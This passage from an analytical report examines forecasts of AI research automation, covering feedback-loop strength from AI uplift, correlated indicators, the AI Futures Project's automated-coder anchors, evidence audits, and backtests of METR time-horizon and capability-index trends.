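To see how uplift changes r, suppose that software efficiency and measured research input both tripled in a year, so that r appears to be 1. Labour accounts for a third of research spending, and uplift began the year at 1 and ended it at an unknown level. If it stayed at 1 (probability 25%), r is still 1. If it reached 1.4 (50%), the logarithm of input grew by an extra $\tfrac{1}{3}\ln 1.4$, and r is 0.91. If it reached 2 (25%), r is 0.83. The probability-weighted average of r across the three cases is 0.91.

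Ignoring uplift therefore makes returns to research look higher than they are. But higher uplift also means AI contributes more to research, which strengthens the feedback loop. An estimate of the loop has to include both effects.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues combine these pieces into one condition for self-sustaining acceleration, with capability measured by the ECI:

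$$r \times e \times k > 1$$

Here $e$ is the proportional increase in research effort for each extra ECI point, and $k$ is the number of ECI points AI systems gain when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of 2.72. The product is the strength of the loop and corresponds to $s \times r$ above, with $s = e \times k$.

They set $r$ to 1 because estimates made before coding agents became common put the growth of both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs at about threefold a year. They set $k$ to 6.5, based on how ECI scores rise with training compute. Doubling efficiency then adds about 4.5 points. The loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

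To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent, and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume uplift was negligible at the start. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold uplift, which gives $\ln 4 / 16$, or 9% per point. This puts the strength of the loop at 0.56, below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. The uplift on human tasks also overstates the gain in total research effort, because labour is only one input to research.

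The conclusion about r is less secure than the one about uplift. Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates of algorithmic progress across the whole development process of 3.5 or 10 times a year, instead of 3. With the same input growth, r would be 1.14 or 2.1. The table shows the resulting strength of the loop.

| Uplift gained over 16 ECI points | r = 1 | r = 1.14 | r = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
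| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 0.64 | 1.18 |

Only the combination of the highest uplift and the fastest progress crosses the threshold. A forecaster can average over the unknowns instead of choosing a cell. Suppose r has a median of 1.4, research effort rises by 4.3% per ECI point (a twofold uplift), and $k$ is 6.5, with log errors of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 respectively. All of these numbers are assumed except the value of $k$. The combined log error is 0.75, so the strength has a median of 0.39, a 90% range of 0.11 to 1.3, and about a 10% chance of exceeding 1. Using only the medians would also give 0.39, but would not show the chance of exceeding 1.

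An average since February 2025 can also hide a recent increase. If the fourfold uplift were real and half of it, on the log scale, had come with the last 4 of the 16 points, the gain over those 4 points would be 17% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect per point to be rising. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. That increase also means research inputs grew faster than their calculation assumes, which would lower r. The most useful data would come from AI companies, which have published almost nothing about how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems.

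Crossing the threshold would not guarantee lasting acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts, in which AI improves one part of the development process until the other parts limit further progress. For example, if the code that runs calculations on the chips is already at half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. Acceleration could also be limited to work that computers can check automatically, such as programming and mathematics. The feedback loop depends only on skills that help with AI research, so it could sustain itself without faster progress in most other kinds of work.

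### How long each round takes

In the equations so far, every improvement immediately speeds up the next one. In practice, developers have to test an idea, then train and deploy a new model before it can help with research. Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time and argues that it largely determines how explosive growth can be.

If every round takes six months, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. Capability therefore can't become infinite by a particular date, however steeply returns rise, though it can still grow faster than any exponential. The singular curve from the previous section requires rounds to get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. If the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into four years. But if the second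 round takes a half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter as long and so on, the total time grows without limit.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times, meaning how long each round of improvement takes, can approach zero. Some rounds are short, such as improving the software around a fixed model, but he expects these gains to run out unless the model also improves. Other rounds, such as developing a new way to make chips, take years. He finds it plausible that growth accelerates as AI replaces slow human work, then continues at a faster but steady exponential rate, and finally levels off. A forecaster who accepts this should give less weight to growth curves that reach infinity in finite time, even if r is well above 1.

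Rising growth rates are not enough to identify a singular curve. Ord describes a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If growth kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the measure would grow faster than any exponential but would never become infinite. More generally, he argues that returns over a finite period can't establish which path a process is on. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

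### Fast growth without self-amplification

Rapid progress is not evidence of a self-sustaining loop by itself, because a company can also speed up by buying more chips and hiring more people. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes this precise with a number similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is how strongly better AI could raise research productivity, $\chi$ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and deployment, and $\sigma$ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. (This $\sigma$ is not the noise term in the random law.) When $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds. In the Jones law, if AI does all the research and the whole gain survives testing and deployment, $\mathcal{R}$ equals $\lambda/\beta$, which is $r$.

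The overall pace of research does not appear in this formula because doubling it doubles both the feedback from each improvement and the rate at which a field uses up its easy ideas. A company could therefore progress very fast with $\mathcal{R}$ at 0.5, as long as its budget keeps growing.

The opposite case is harder to detect. Suppose $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.2, each round takes six months, and ideas get harder at a rate of 1 per year. In Burtsev's equations, the effect of a small improvement then takes about five and a half years to double. Even with unlimited research effort it would take 1.9 years, because each round would still take six months. The loop would already have passed the threshold, but growth would look almost the same as before.

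This limits what a forecaster can conclude from METR's finding that Anthropic's ECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Either stronger feedback or faster growth in computing power could have caused the change. To distinguish the two, a forecaster needs estimates of how much AI adds to research, and of how fast research gets harder, over several successive rounds. If a round takes six months, AI companies have completed only about three since February 2025.

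Measurements at a single company could also miss part of the loop, because companies learn from each other. In Burtsev's extension to several companies, two firms might each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from the other's. Neither firm's internal data would show a self-sustaining loop, even though the two together would have a reproduction number of 1.1.

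## Combining indicators that share errors

Time horizons, benchmark indices, uplift surveys and company revenues all contain some information about how fast AI capability grows. A joint model uses them together by treating the growth rate $g$ as one unknown behind all of them. Each indicator then gives an estimate $y_i$ with two kinds of error:

$$y_i = g + c + e_i$$

The error $e_i$ affects only one indicator, while the shared error $c$ affects all of them. For example, if AI companies train heavily on short programming tasks that resemble benchmarks, scores on many benchmarks will rise faster than ability does. A forecaster can multiply the indicators' likelihoods only if $c$ is negligible. Otherwise they would count the shared part of the evidence once for every indicator.

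### What three estimates are worth

Suppose three indicators each estimate the number of doublings a year with an error of 0.6. If the errors are independent, their average has an error of $0.6/\sqrt{3} = 0.35$. If any two of the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6^2\,(1 + 2 \times 0.6)}{3}} = 0.51$$

By the formula used earlier for repeated attempts at one task, the three estimates are then equivalent to $3/(1 + 2 \times 0.6)$, or about 1.4, independent ones. More indicators of the same kind would hardly help. Even a hundred would leave an error of about 0.47, because the shared error does not average out.

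With the earlier prior of 1.8 ± 0.6 doublings a year and three indicators that average 2.8, a forecaster who assumes the indicators are independent gets a doubling time of 143 days, with a 95% interval of 116 to 186. Accounting for the correlation gives 154 days, with an interval of 116 to 226. Assuming independence therefore wrongly excludes doubling times between 186 and 226 days.

Agreement between estimates is also weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. Two of these estimates would typically differ by about 0.85 doublings a year if their errors were independent. A correlation of 0.6 would reduce that difference to about 0.54, even if both estimates were badly wrong.

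When two indicators share errors, the less precise one can add nothing to the combined estimate. If one estimate has a standard error of 0.4 and another has a standard error of 0.8, the second should get 20% of the weight when their errors are independent and none when their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

### From a time-horizon trend to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has the most detailed published forecast that combines several indicators. The group forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder (AC), an AI system that could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. *AI Futures Model* (2025), the December 2025 version, used METR's time horizon as its only anchor.

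The calculation first extends METR's trend to the horizon that the forecaster thinks an AC would need. This gives the required level of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The model then simulates how fast effective compute will grow, given the supply of chips, the number of researchers and the help they get from AI. In each simulation, an AC arrives when effective compute reaches the required level.

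In an invented example, AC requires ten more doublings of the horizon, and each tenfold rise in effective compute produces three. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, AC is 3.3 years away. If a shortage of chips slows growth to fivefold a year, AC is 4.8 years away. If AI assistance raises growth to twentyfold a year, AC is 2.6 years away. The model repeats the calculation many times with different parameter values, drawn from distributions that the forecaster chose.

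The forecast date for AC depends heavily on the required horizon and the shape of the trend. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, asked whether AC would need a horizon of one month or 100 years. The gap is about ten doublings, or 3.4 years at four months each. He preferred a trend that grows faster than exponentially. A plain exponential made his AC date five years later, 2034, but using the recent four-month doubling time changed it to 2030.

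Both main forecasters then used their judgement to adjust the results. Eli Lifland's parameters gave a median of late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032 because the model might contain unknown mistakes and a lack of training data might slow progress. He also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the distribution in both directions.

Lifland had some reason to allow for modelling mistakes. The group's previous model had implicitly assumed that software progress doesn't get harder, and correcting this and other modelling choices made the median date for full coding automation roughly three to five years later. The AI Futures Project attributes more of this change to better modelling than to new data. Such a mistake would shift the date under any anchor, so adding anchors doesn't protect against it.

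In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier again, after coding progressed faster than it had expected. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved to mid-2030.

### Uplift as an anchor

According to AI Futures Project records, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead added two more anchors, coding uplift and revenue, on 16 August 2026. They expected uplift to be the best of the three because it is clearer how much uplift an AC would provide than how long its time horizon would be.

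The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Subtracting 1 leaves only the part of the speedup that AI adds. If $u_0$ is today's uplift, $u_{AC}$ the uplift at AC, and $D$ the doubling time of uplift minus 1, the remaining time is

$$D \times \log_2\frac{u_{AC} - 1}{u_0 - 1}$$

Kokotajlo's medians in the AI Futures Project's August update were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at AC, and a doubling time of 5 months. These values put AC $5 \times \log_2 19 = 21$ months away, in May 2028. The table starts from mid-August 2026 and changes one of these values at a time.

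| Change to Kokotajlo's values | Doublings needed | AC date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now 1.04 | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| Uplift now 1.4 | 5.6 | December 2028 |
| Uplift now 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time 7 months | 4.2 | February 2029 |
| Uplift at AC 10 | 3.2 | December 2027 |
| Uplift at AC 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |

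The uplift at AC matters less than the required time horizon did, since any value from 10 to 32 keeps the date within nine months. But today's uplift is so uncertain that much of this advantage disappears. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. METR thinks those figures are too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The high estimate, a geometric mean of 4, comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff. Changing today's uplift from 1.04 to 4 moves the date by two years and seven months.

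The doubling time is also poorly measured. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 rose twelvefold, or 3.6 doublings, which is one every two months. But the later survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above Anthropic's usual capability trend. Correcting for this stretches the period from seven months to about a year and the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who both think uplift grows more slowly.

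The AI Futures Project points out that exaggerating the added speedup (uplift minus 1) by a constant factor would not affect this doubling time. But the earlier figure is a median among people selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding agent, while the later one is a geometric mean, so the two may not be comparable. When uplift is close to 1, a small error in it produces a proportionally large error in the added speedup. If the comparable starting value was 1.5 instead of 1.25, the doubling time rises from 3.5 months to nearly 5.

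The full model replaces the simple exponential with a description of which coding tasks AI can do. The share of tasks automated follows an S-shaped curve as capability rises. The effect of this share on uplift depends on today's uplift, how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty, and the capability at which AI can do all of them, which is the capability needed for AC. The time-horizon and revenue anchors set that capability directly. The uplift anchor instead sets it indirectly, by matching the curve to today's doubling time.

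### The argument over current uplift

METR's research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) deliberately drops much of this structure. Its model is based on the AI Futures Model but is more conservative, leaving out full coding automation and superhuman judgement about which research to do. Its median date for more than 99% automation of AI research and development is late 2032. In most of its simulations, research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035.

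This milestone differs from AC, which concerns only coding, so the two dates do not directly conflict. The models are too similar for the simpler one to independently confirm the other. But the simpler model does show that very large gains in research output do not depend on the original's two most aggressive features.

In an online exchange before the August update, the note's author and a member of the AI Futures team discussed how much current uplift could inform a forecast. The author started from an uplift of 1.6, the median given on the team's website. The team member replied that the website was out of date and the figure should be 1.8. In the simple formula, that correction moves AC by only about two months.

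They were less sure what such a figure means for research. Both numbers describe parallel uplift, as if a company had 1.8 times as many software engineers. Research speeds up by less than that. The AI Futures Model takes the square root of parallel uplift, which gives a speedup of 1.34. The note uses a power between roughly 0.1 and 0.3 instead, which gives 1.06 to 1.19. The same answer about coding can therefore imply a research speedup anywhere from 6% to 34%, depending on the conversion.

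The AI Futures team member saw very little evidence about current uplift or its trend, and doubted that uplift could give much narrower intervals than other methods. The note's author agreed that better data were needed, and argued that modelling uplift through the automated share of coding doesn't remove the uncertainty, because nobody can measure that share any better than uplift itself. The team member replied that the S-shaped curve was used only to predict how AI speeds up progress before AC, not to set the capability AC requires.

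That reply no longer applies to the August version, whose uplift anchor uses the same curve to set that requirement. The objection is therefore stronger now than when the note was written. The newer surveys add information, but their respondents all work for one company, and the forecast depends on how fast those employees' answers rose.

### Revenue as an anchor

The revenue anchor assumes that the leading AI developer's annualised revenue is an exponential function of its ECI score. So far revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, and the ECI rises by about 15 points a year, which implies tenfold revenue growth a year. The AI Futures Project expects a slowdown soon and uses a median of five- to sevenfold growth a year. The forecaster also has to guess how much a company would earn when it achieves AC. At sixfold growth a year, a tenfold error in that guess moves the predicted date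 of AC by 15 months.

Revenue is price times quantity, and capability affects both only indirectly. If revenue grows sixfold while the price per unit of use falls by 40%, use has grown tenfold. Competition can lower prices without any change in capability. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's site points out that capability could rise without limit while several equally good companies compete the revenue away. Revenue from trial projects and from computing deals that suppliers finance could also grow without better AI, and another reader distrusts revenue because much of it comes from these sources.

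Adoption also takes time. Firms have to test a system, change how they work and sign contracts, so this year's revenue partly reflects last year's models. A constant delay doesn't bias a steady growth rate, but it hides a recent acceleration. The AI Futures Project adds that revenue depends on a company's profit margins and on how much computing power it uses to serve customers. Its revenue curve includes neither, so the project allows for them by judgement, choosing a growth rate below the historical one.

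Revenue can be informative because customers pay for useful work, whatever the benchmarks show. Its errors also come from different sources, such as price competition, which doesn't affect time horizons. Mistakes in METR's task lengths, in turn, don't affect sales. Adding a noisy indicator with independent errors can reduce the pooled error more than adding a precise one that shares the others' errors. For example, two of the earlier estimates, with errors of 0.6 and correlations of 0.6, pool to an error of 0.54. A third of the same kind lowers this to 0.51, while an independent indicator with twice the error, 1.2, lowers it to 0.49.

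In December 2025, Kokotajlo gave some weight to an even simpler extrapolation, in which revenue of about $20 billion, multiplying by 4.1 each year, would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project noted that every earlier fast-growing technology sector had eventually levelled off, and that it is unclear what level of revenue would indicate general AI.

### What the agreement between the anchors is worth

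All three anchors gave similar AC dates. Kokotajlo found this striking because he had chosen the parameters without working out the results. He described the answers as independent and became slightly more confident. For his forecast, he took the model's median and moved it one month earlier to account for how closely events had tracked AI 2027, the scenario the group published in April 2025. Halstead was more cautious and lowered the probabilities of AC the model gave him, from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035.

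The three answers are not statistically independent. Each anchor sets the capability that AC requires, but the estimates of when AI companies will reach it all depend on the same projections of compute and research labour. The same people also chose the parameters for every anchor, with their earlier forecasts in mind. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift parameters.

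The group combines the anchors as a weighted mixture, drawing a share of the simulations from each. This is more cautious than multiplying likelihoods. Suppose each anchor gives a bell curve around the same date with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. The mixture has the same standard deviation, even though the anchors agree. Multiplying the curves as if they were independent would reduce it to 0.87 years, and allowing for a correlation of 0.6 would give 1.28 years. If the correlation is at least that high, as the shared projections suggest, Kokotajlo was right to become only slightly more confident.

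Only part of this procedure is Bayesian. It marginalises over uncertain parameters by running many simulations, as Bayesian forecasters do, but the parameter distributions are judgements made after looking at surveys, trends and other researchers' opinions. No likelihood determines how far each piece of evidence should shift those distributions. The anchor weights and final adjustments are also judgements, although a forecaster can use Bayes' rule informally in making them.

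Kokotajlo used his judgement to combine three estimates of uplift (METR's 1.04 to 1.2, Anthropic's 4 and Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7) into a figure of 2. An equally weighted geometric average of uplift minus 1, with 1.12 for METR's range, gives an uplift of about 1.6 and an AC date three months later than his figure does. His higher figure is reasonable if METR's result is too low for the reason METR gives. Greenblatt's estimate also covers all research labour, and the uplift for coding alone is presumably higher.

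The authors give uplift the most weight because its value at AC is clearer and its trend is closer to exponential, though they concede that the time horizon is easier to measure. The weights matter little while the anchors agree. If each anchor gave a 60% chance of AC by the end of 2028, for example, any set of weights would give 60%. If assuming a plain exponential lowered the time-horizon anchor's figure to 10%, the combined chance would be 48% with a quarter of the weight on that anchor and 35% with half. In this example, the shape of the time-horizon trend matters at least as much as the anchor's weight.

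Newer evidence has already made the August forecast out of date. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project published an update titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes the update as one of several reactions to METR's report on AI research at Anthropic. thezvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 below 50%, lower than the project does. Forecasts revised in response to the same report are not separate pieces of evidence, so anyone who averages them should treat them as highly correlated.

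### An audit of the shared evidence

Costa's August 2026 audit shows how much of the public evidence comes from the same source. Costa collected records for 62 AI systems to relate training compute to capability, but only seven had both a compute estimate and a METR 50% horizon. METR had measured 26 systems, all of them closed, meaning that their developers do not release the trained model for others to run. Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one released in 2026. All 35 open systems had compute estimates, but none had a METR horizon.

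More data of the same kind would not close this gap, because the missing values are not random. Developers decide whether to disclose compute, and they have not disclosed it for the recent closed systems that matter most for a forecast. A model that predicts capability from effective compute, such as the AI Futures Model, must therefore rely on assumptions where direct comparisons would be most useful. In August the AI Futures Project called it increasingly doubtful that a single number for training compute determines capability, and made the ECI its default display.

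Costa also counted the sources of 71 quantitative results. There were 16, but 52 of the results came from METR's time-horizon programme. The squares of the sources' shares add up to 0.542, and 1 divided by 0.542 is 1.85, so the evidence is as concentrated as if it came from fewer than two equally large sources.

This number measures concentration, not the correlation of errors, so a forecaster can't put it directly into the formula for pooled estimates. The selection of systems probably exaggerates the concentration, because Costa chose many of them for an analysis that needed METR's data. METR's 52 results are still useful for estimating a trend, since an error that affects every horizon equally doesn't change the slope. But the other sources are too few to show whether METR's methods distort the slope.

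METR's change of test suite illustrates the risk. Costa compared seven systems measured on both suites and found that each doubling of the time horizon on the old suite corresponded to 1.21 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). At that ratio, changing suites alone would shorten the measured doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 137, close to the 131 days METR reports for the new suite. Seven systems are too few to estimate the ratio well, and reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 31.

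Costa recommends that every dated forecast come with six things:

- a precise target
- the test version, and how it relates to earlier versions
- the exact system, tools, scoring method and computing budget
- the cases in which someone measured both predictor and outcome, with a model of the missing ones
- the sources, how far they depend on each other, and any independent replications
- a plan, fixed in advance, for testing the forecast on later data

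The uplift anchor does well on the first of these because its definition of AC is clear. It does much worse on the fourth and fifth. The survey trend behind its doubling time links uplift to capability for only two models, both from Anthropic. Repeating surveys at several companies, with the same questions and method of choosing respondents, would improve the forecast more than adding another anchor that uses the same projections.

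### One capability or several

Combining indicators also assumes that they measure the same thing. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tests this assumption on 96 AI model versions that had scores on all twelve benchmarks of a public leaderboard. Four are economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks that require many steps with software tools. The other eight cover areas such as academic knowledge and scientific programming.

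The first test uses factor analysis, which estimates a few hidden scores, called factors, that could account for the correlations among the benchmarks. In a three-factor version, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variation. The data supported only one factor under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance, and the economic benchmarks did not form a separate one. This supports treating paid-work and academic tests as evidence of one latent capability.

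The second test predicts a model's score on each economic benchmark from its scores on the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of those eleven scores accounted for 77% of the variation in the withheld scores, and three factors raised this to 81%. The gain is small, but its 95% interval excludes zero. It appeared with linear prediction methods, but the simple average predicted better with methods based on decision trees, which fitted the economic benchmarks less well. The three factors also improved linear predictions of the eight non-economic benchmarks, so the information they add is not specific to economic work.

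These results favour a joint model with one general capability term and smaller terms for groups of related benchmarks. If the model had only the general term, a forecaster would treat a strength that several benchmarks reward, such as skill at using software tools, as independent evidence of general progress from each benchmark.

Benchmarks appear to measure a single ability partly because newer models tend to do better on everything. Release date accounts for about half of the variation in the first factor. After Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%, although the size of that fall is very uncertain. Two indicators that both rise every year will correlate even if they measure different abilities. To check for this, a forecaster can compare models released within a few months of each other and see whether those that lead on one indicator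 also lead on the others.

The leaderboard doesn't show whether revenue belongs in the same model, because its economic benchmarks score the quality of work under fixed conditions, while sales also depend on market conditions. A joint model that includes revenue needs a separate term for market conditions, and the prior should let that term change from year to year.

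## Checking stated uncertainty against what happened

An uncertainty interval looks the same whether its assumptions are right or wrong, so a forecaster can check them only by comparing forecasts with later results. The assumptions behind growth estimates have already failed more than once.

### Freeze, forecast, score

A backtest imitates a forecast made in the past. The forecaster picks a date and sets aside everything that became known after it, including later corrections to older measurements. She fits her statistical model to the remaining data and writes down an interval or a probability for each later result before looking at any of them.

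The simplest check is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the outcome. But coverage is easy to game, because nine absurdly wide intervals and one absurdly narrow one give the 90% that a calibrated forecaster should reach. Scoring rules avoid this by rewarding precision as well. For a yes-or-no event with stated probability $p$, let $o$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then

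$$\text{Brier score} = (p - o)^2, \qquad \text{log score} = \ln(\text{probability given to what happened})$$

Low Brier scores and high log scores are good. Suppose seven of ten events happen, and three forecasters each gave the same probability to all ten:

| Stated probability | Coverage-style check | Average Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% happened | 0.21 | −0.61 |
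| 90% | 70% happened | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 99% | 70% happened | 0.29 | −1.39 |

Both rules are proper, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes. The log score penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong much more heavily than the other rule does. For a quantity such as a time horizon, the log score is the logarithm of the forecast's density at the measured value.

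A score can only test predictions of the data the forecaster withheld. When Nguyen and Fithian compared success curves, they withheld tasks rather than later AI systems, and their statistical models don't include release dates. Their scores are therefore evidence about how to measure a horizon, but not about how fast horizons will grow.

A few forecasts of one trend are also weak evidence about calibration. Suppose a forecaster predicts the horizon one year ahead every month for a year. Consecutive forecasts share eleven of their twelve months. If surprises in different months are independent, the average correlation between two of the twelve forecast errors is 0.64. By the formula used earlier for repeated attempts at a task, the twelve forecasts are equivalent to $12/(1 + 11 \times 0.64)$, or about 1.5, independent ones. A single change in the trend's pace could make nearly all of them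 miss, and an overconfident forecaster could look well calibrated after a year without large surprises.

### METR's trend, tested from February 2025

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and METR's doubling time was then 207 days. Claude Opus 4.5 followed 273 days later and Claude Opus 4.6 after 346 days. The trend therefore predicts

$$60 \times 2^{273/207} = 150 \text{ minutes} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 60 \times 2^{346/207} = 191 \text{ minutes}$$

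METR measured 320 and 719 minutes. The forecasts were too low by 1.1 and 1.9 doublings.

Whether these count as failures depends on how wide the intervals were. A forecaster who considered only the uncertainty in the growth rate might have used an error of 0.16 doublings a year, the figure implied by METR's later interval of 162 to 223 days. A more careful forecaster would have added the measurement error of the starting horizon (0.44 doublings), a similar error for the new measurement (0.54), and scatter of 0.4 doublings for each model, as assumed in the worked example.

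| Errors included | 95% interval, November 2025 | 95% interval, February 2026 | Total log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate only | 128–176 minutes | 156–234 minutes | −123.5 |
| Measurement error and scatter as well | 44–511 minutes | 56–656 minutes | −4.6 |
| Best constant spread in hindsight | 18 minutes–21 hours | 23 minutes–26 hours | −3.7 |

Both results fall far outside the narrow intervals. The wider intervals contain the first result and just miss the second. An interval symmetric on the log scale would have needed to run from 51 minutes to 12 hours to include 719 minutes, which implies a standard deviation of about one doubling.

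The two misses are not independent failures, because both forecasts start from the same measurement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the wider error budget, the two forecasts' errors have a correlation of about 0.45.

That starting measurement is doubtful. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed almost 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, give or take 15 points, but none of those lasting two to four. The logistic curve fitted these results badly, and the point where it crossed 50% gave METR's original figure of 59 minutes. If the true horizon had been 90 minutes, the misses would shrink to 0.5 and 1.3 doublings. But if Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above the trend when it came out, a forecast from the trend line would have missed by more.

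METR also changed its tasks between the forecast and the outcome. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks that determined the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR needed longer ones. The change had little effect on the first miss. On the older suite, the forecast for Opus 4.5 would have been 140 minutes, still about one doubling below the measured 289 minutes.

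The March 2026 correction matters more for that model, because it could have cut the 320 minutes to as little as 256 and the miss to 0.8 doublings. The 719 minutes for Opus 4.6 already include the correction, but the 95% interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. Even without the public tasks, though, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 7 hours, more than twice the forecast.

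### The capability index, tested from September 2024

Ho and colleagues ran a similar test on the capability scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They extended a straight line through the scores of models that had set records up to the start of September 2024, and compared it with the records of the following year. The line slightly underestimated those later records.

They had chosen the date to be as unfavourable as possible, just before the first reasoning models. Reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, set every later record in their data. A forecaster who used only earlier scores could not have foreseen this change.

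Their later estimates indicate how large such a miss could be. On the paper's original scale, where GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, the leading score rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. Extending the slower rate for a year from September 2024 would fall short by about 0.34 units, or seven months of progress at the overall average of 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). The line in the backtest should have missed by less, because it could also use models released between April and September.

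The forecasts in this backtest and the one on METR's trend were both too low, but the two tests cover much of the same period and many of the same companies' models, so they are closer to one observation of a speed-up than to two.

Ho and colleagues also published a forecast for October 2028, which nobody can score yet. If the average rate continues, their conversion to time horizons gives a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

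### Forecasts made by judgement

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting competitions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. Respondents forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI system would reach by the end of 2026. The record when the survey began was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

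On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. This already exceeded the public's median forecast, and the experts' median was only 10% higher, with more than seven months left before the forecast date.

The experts' median implies one doubling every 216 days from the start of the survey. The typical panellist had apparently extended METR's long-run trend and given little weight to the faster pace since 2023. The experts were more cautious still in their other answer, which gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon reaches eight hours by 2030. The superforecasters' median was 2028. From 3.1 hours in May 2026, even one doubling every 197 days would bring the horizon to eight hours in early February 2027.

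If forecasts are well calibrated, half of all outcomes should fall above the median, so results above it do not prove poor calibration. Calculating a proper score requires each panellist's full distribution. Panellists who answered after 8 May could have known the new result, so a strict test would score them separately.

In January 2026, an AI researcher who now works at METR expected the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year to be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40, according to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). After METR's result for Opus 4.6, she thought the year-end figure would exceed 100 hours. If her January distribution was roughly a bell curve on the log scale, it gave that outcome a probability below 1%.

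The new measurement alone did not justify such a large revision. Her January median implied about 6.7 hours for early February. METR measured 12 hours, which is 0.85 doublings higher but within the measurement's standard error of 0.93 doublings. She also cited other evidence, though. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months.

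How cheating is scored could determine whether her January range was right. The two extreme figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are 11 hours, which is below her range, and 270 hours, which is far above it. A forecast therefore has to specify the scoring rule as well as the quantity and the date.

#### Grading a scenario

The AI Futures Project grades its scenario AI 2027 by estimating how fast events have moved compared with the story. Its August 2026 update, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, estimated that events had moved at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. An automated coder, a system that could replace a company's programmers, would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

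By those dates, the scenario reaches this milestone about 20 months after its publication in April 2025. Dividing 20 months by the pace gives the forecast time from publication, so paces of 70% and 90% give dates only about six months apart. The true uncertainty is much larger, because the calculation assumes events will keep moving at the same fraction of the scenario's speed even as the scenario speeds up.

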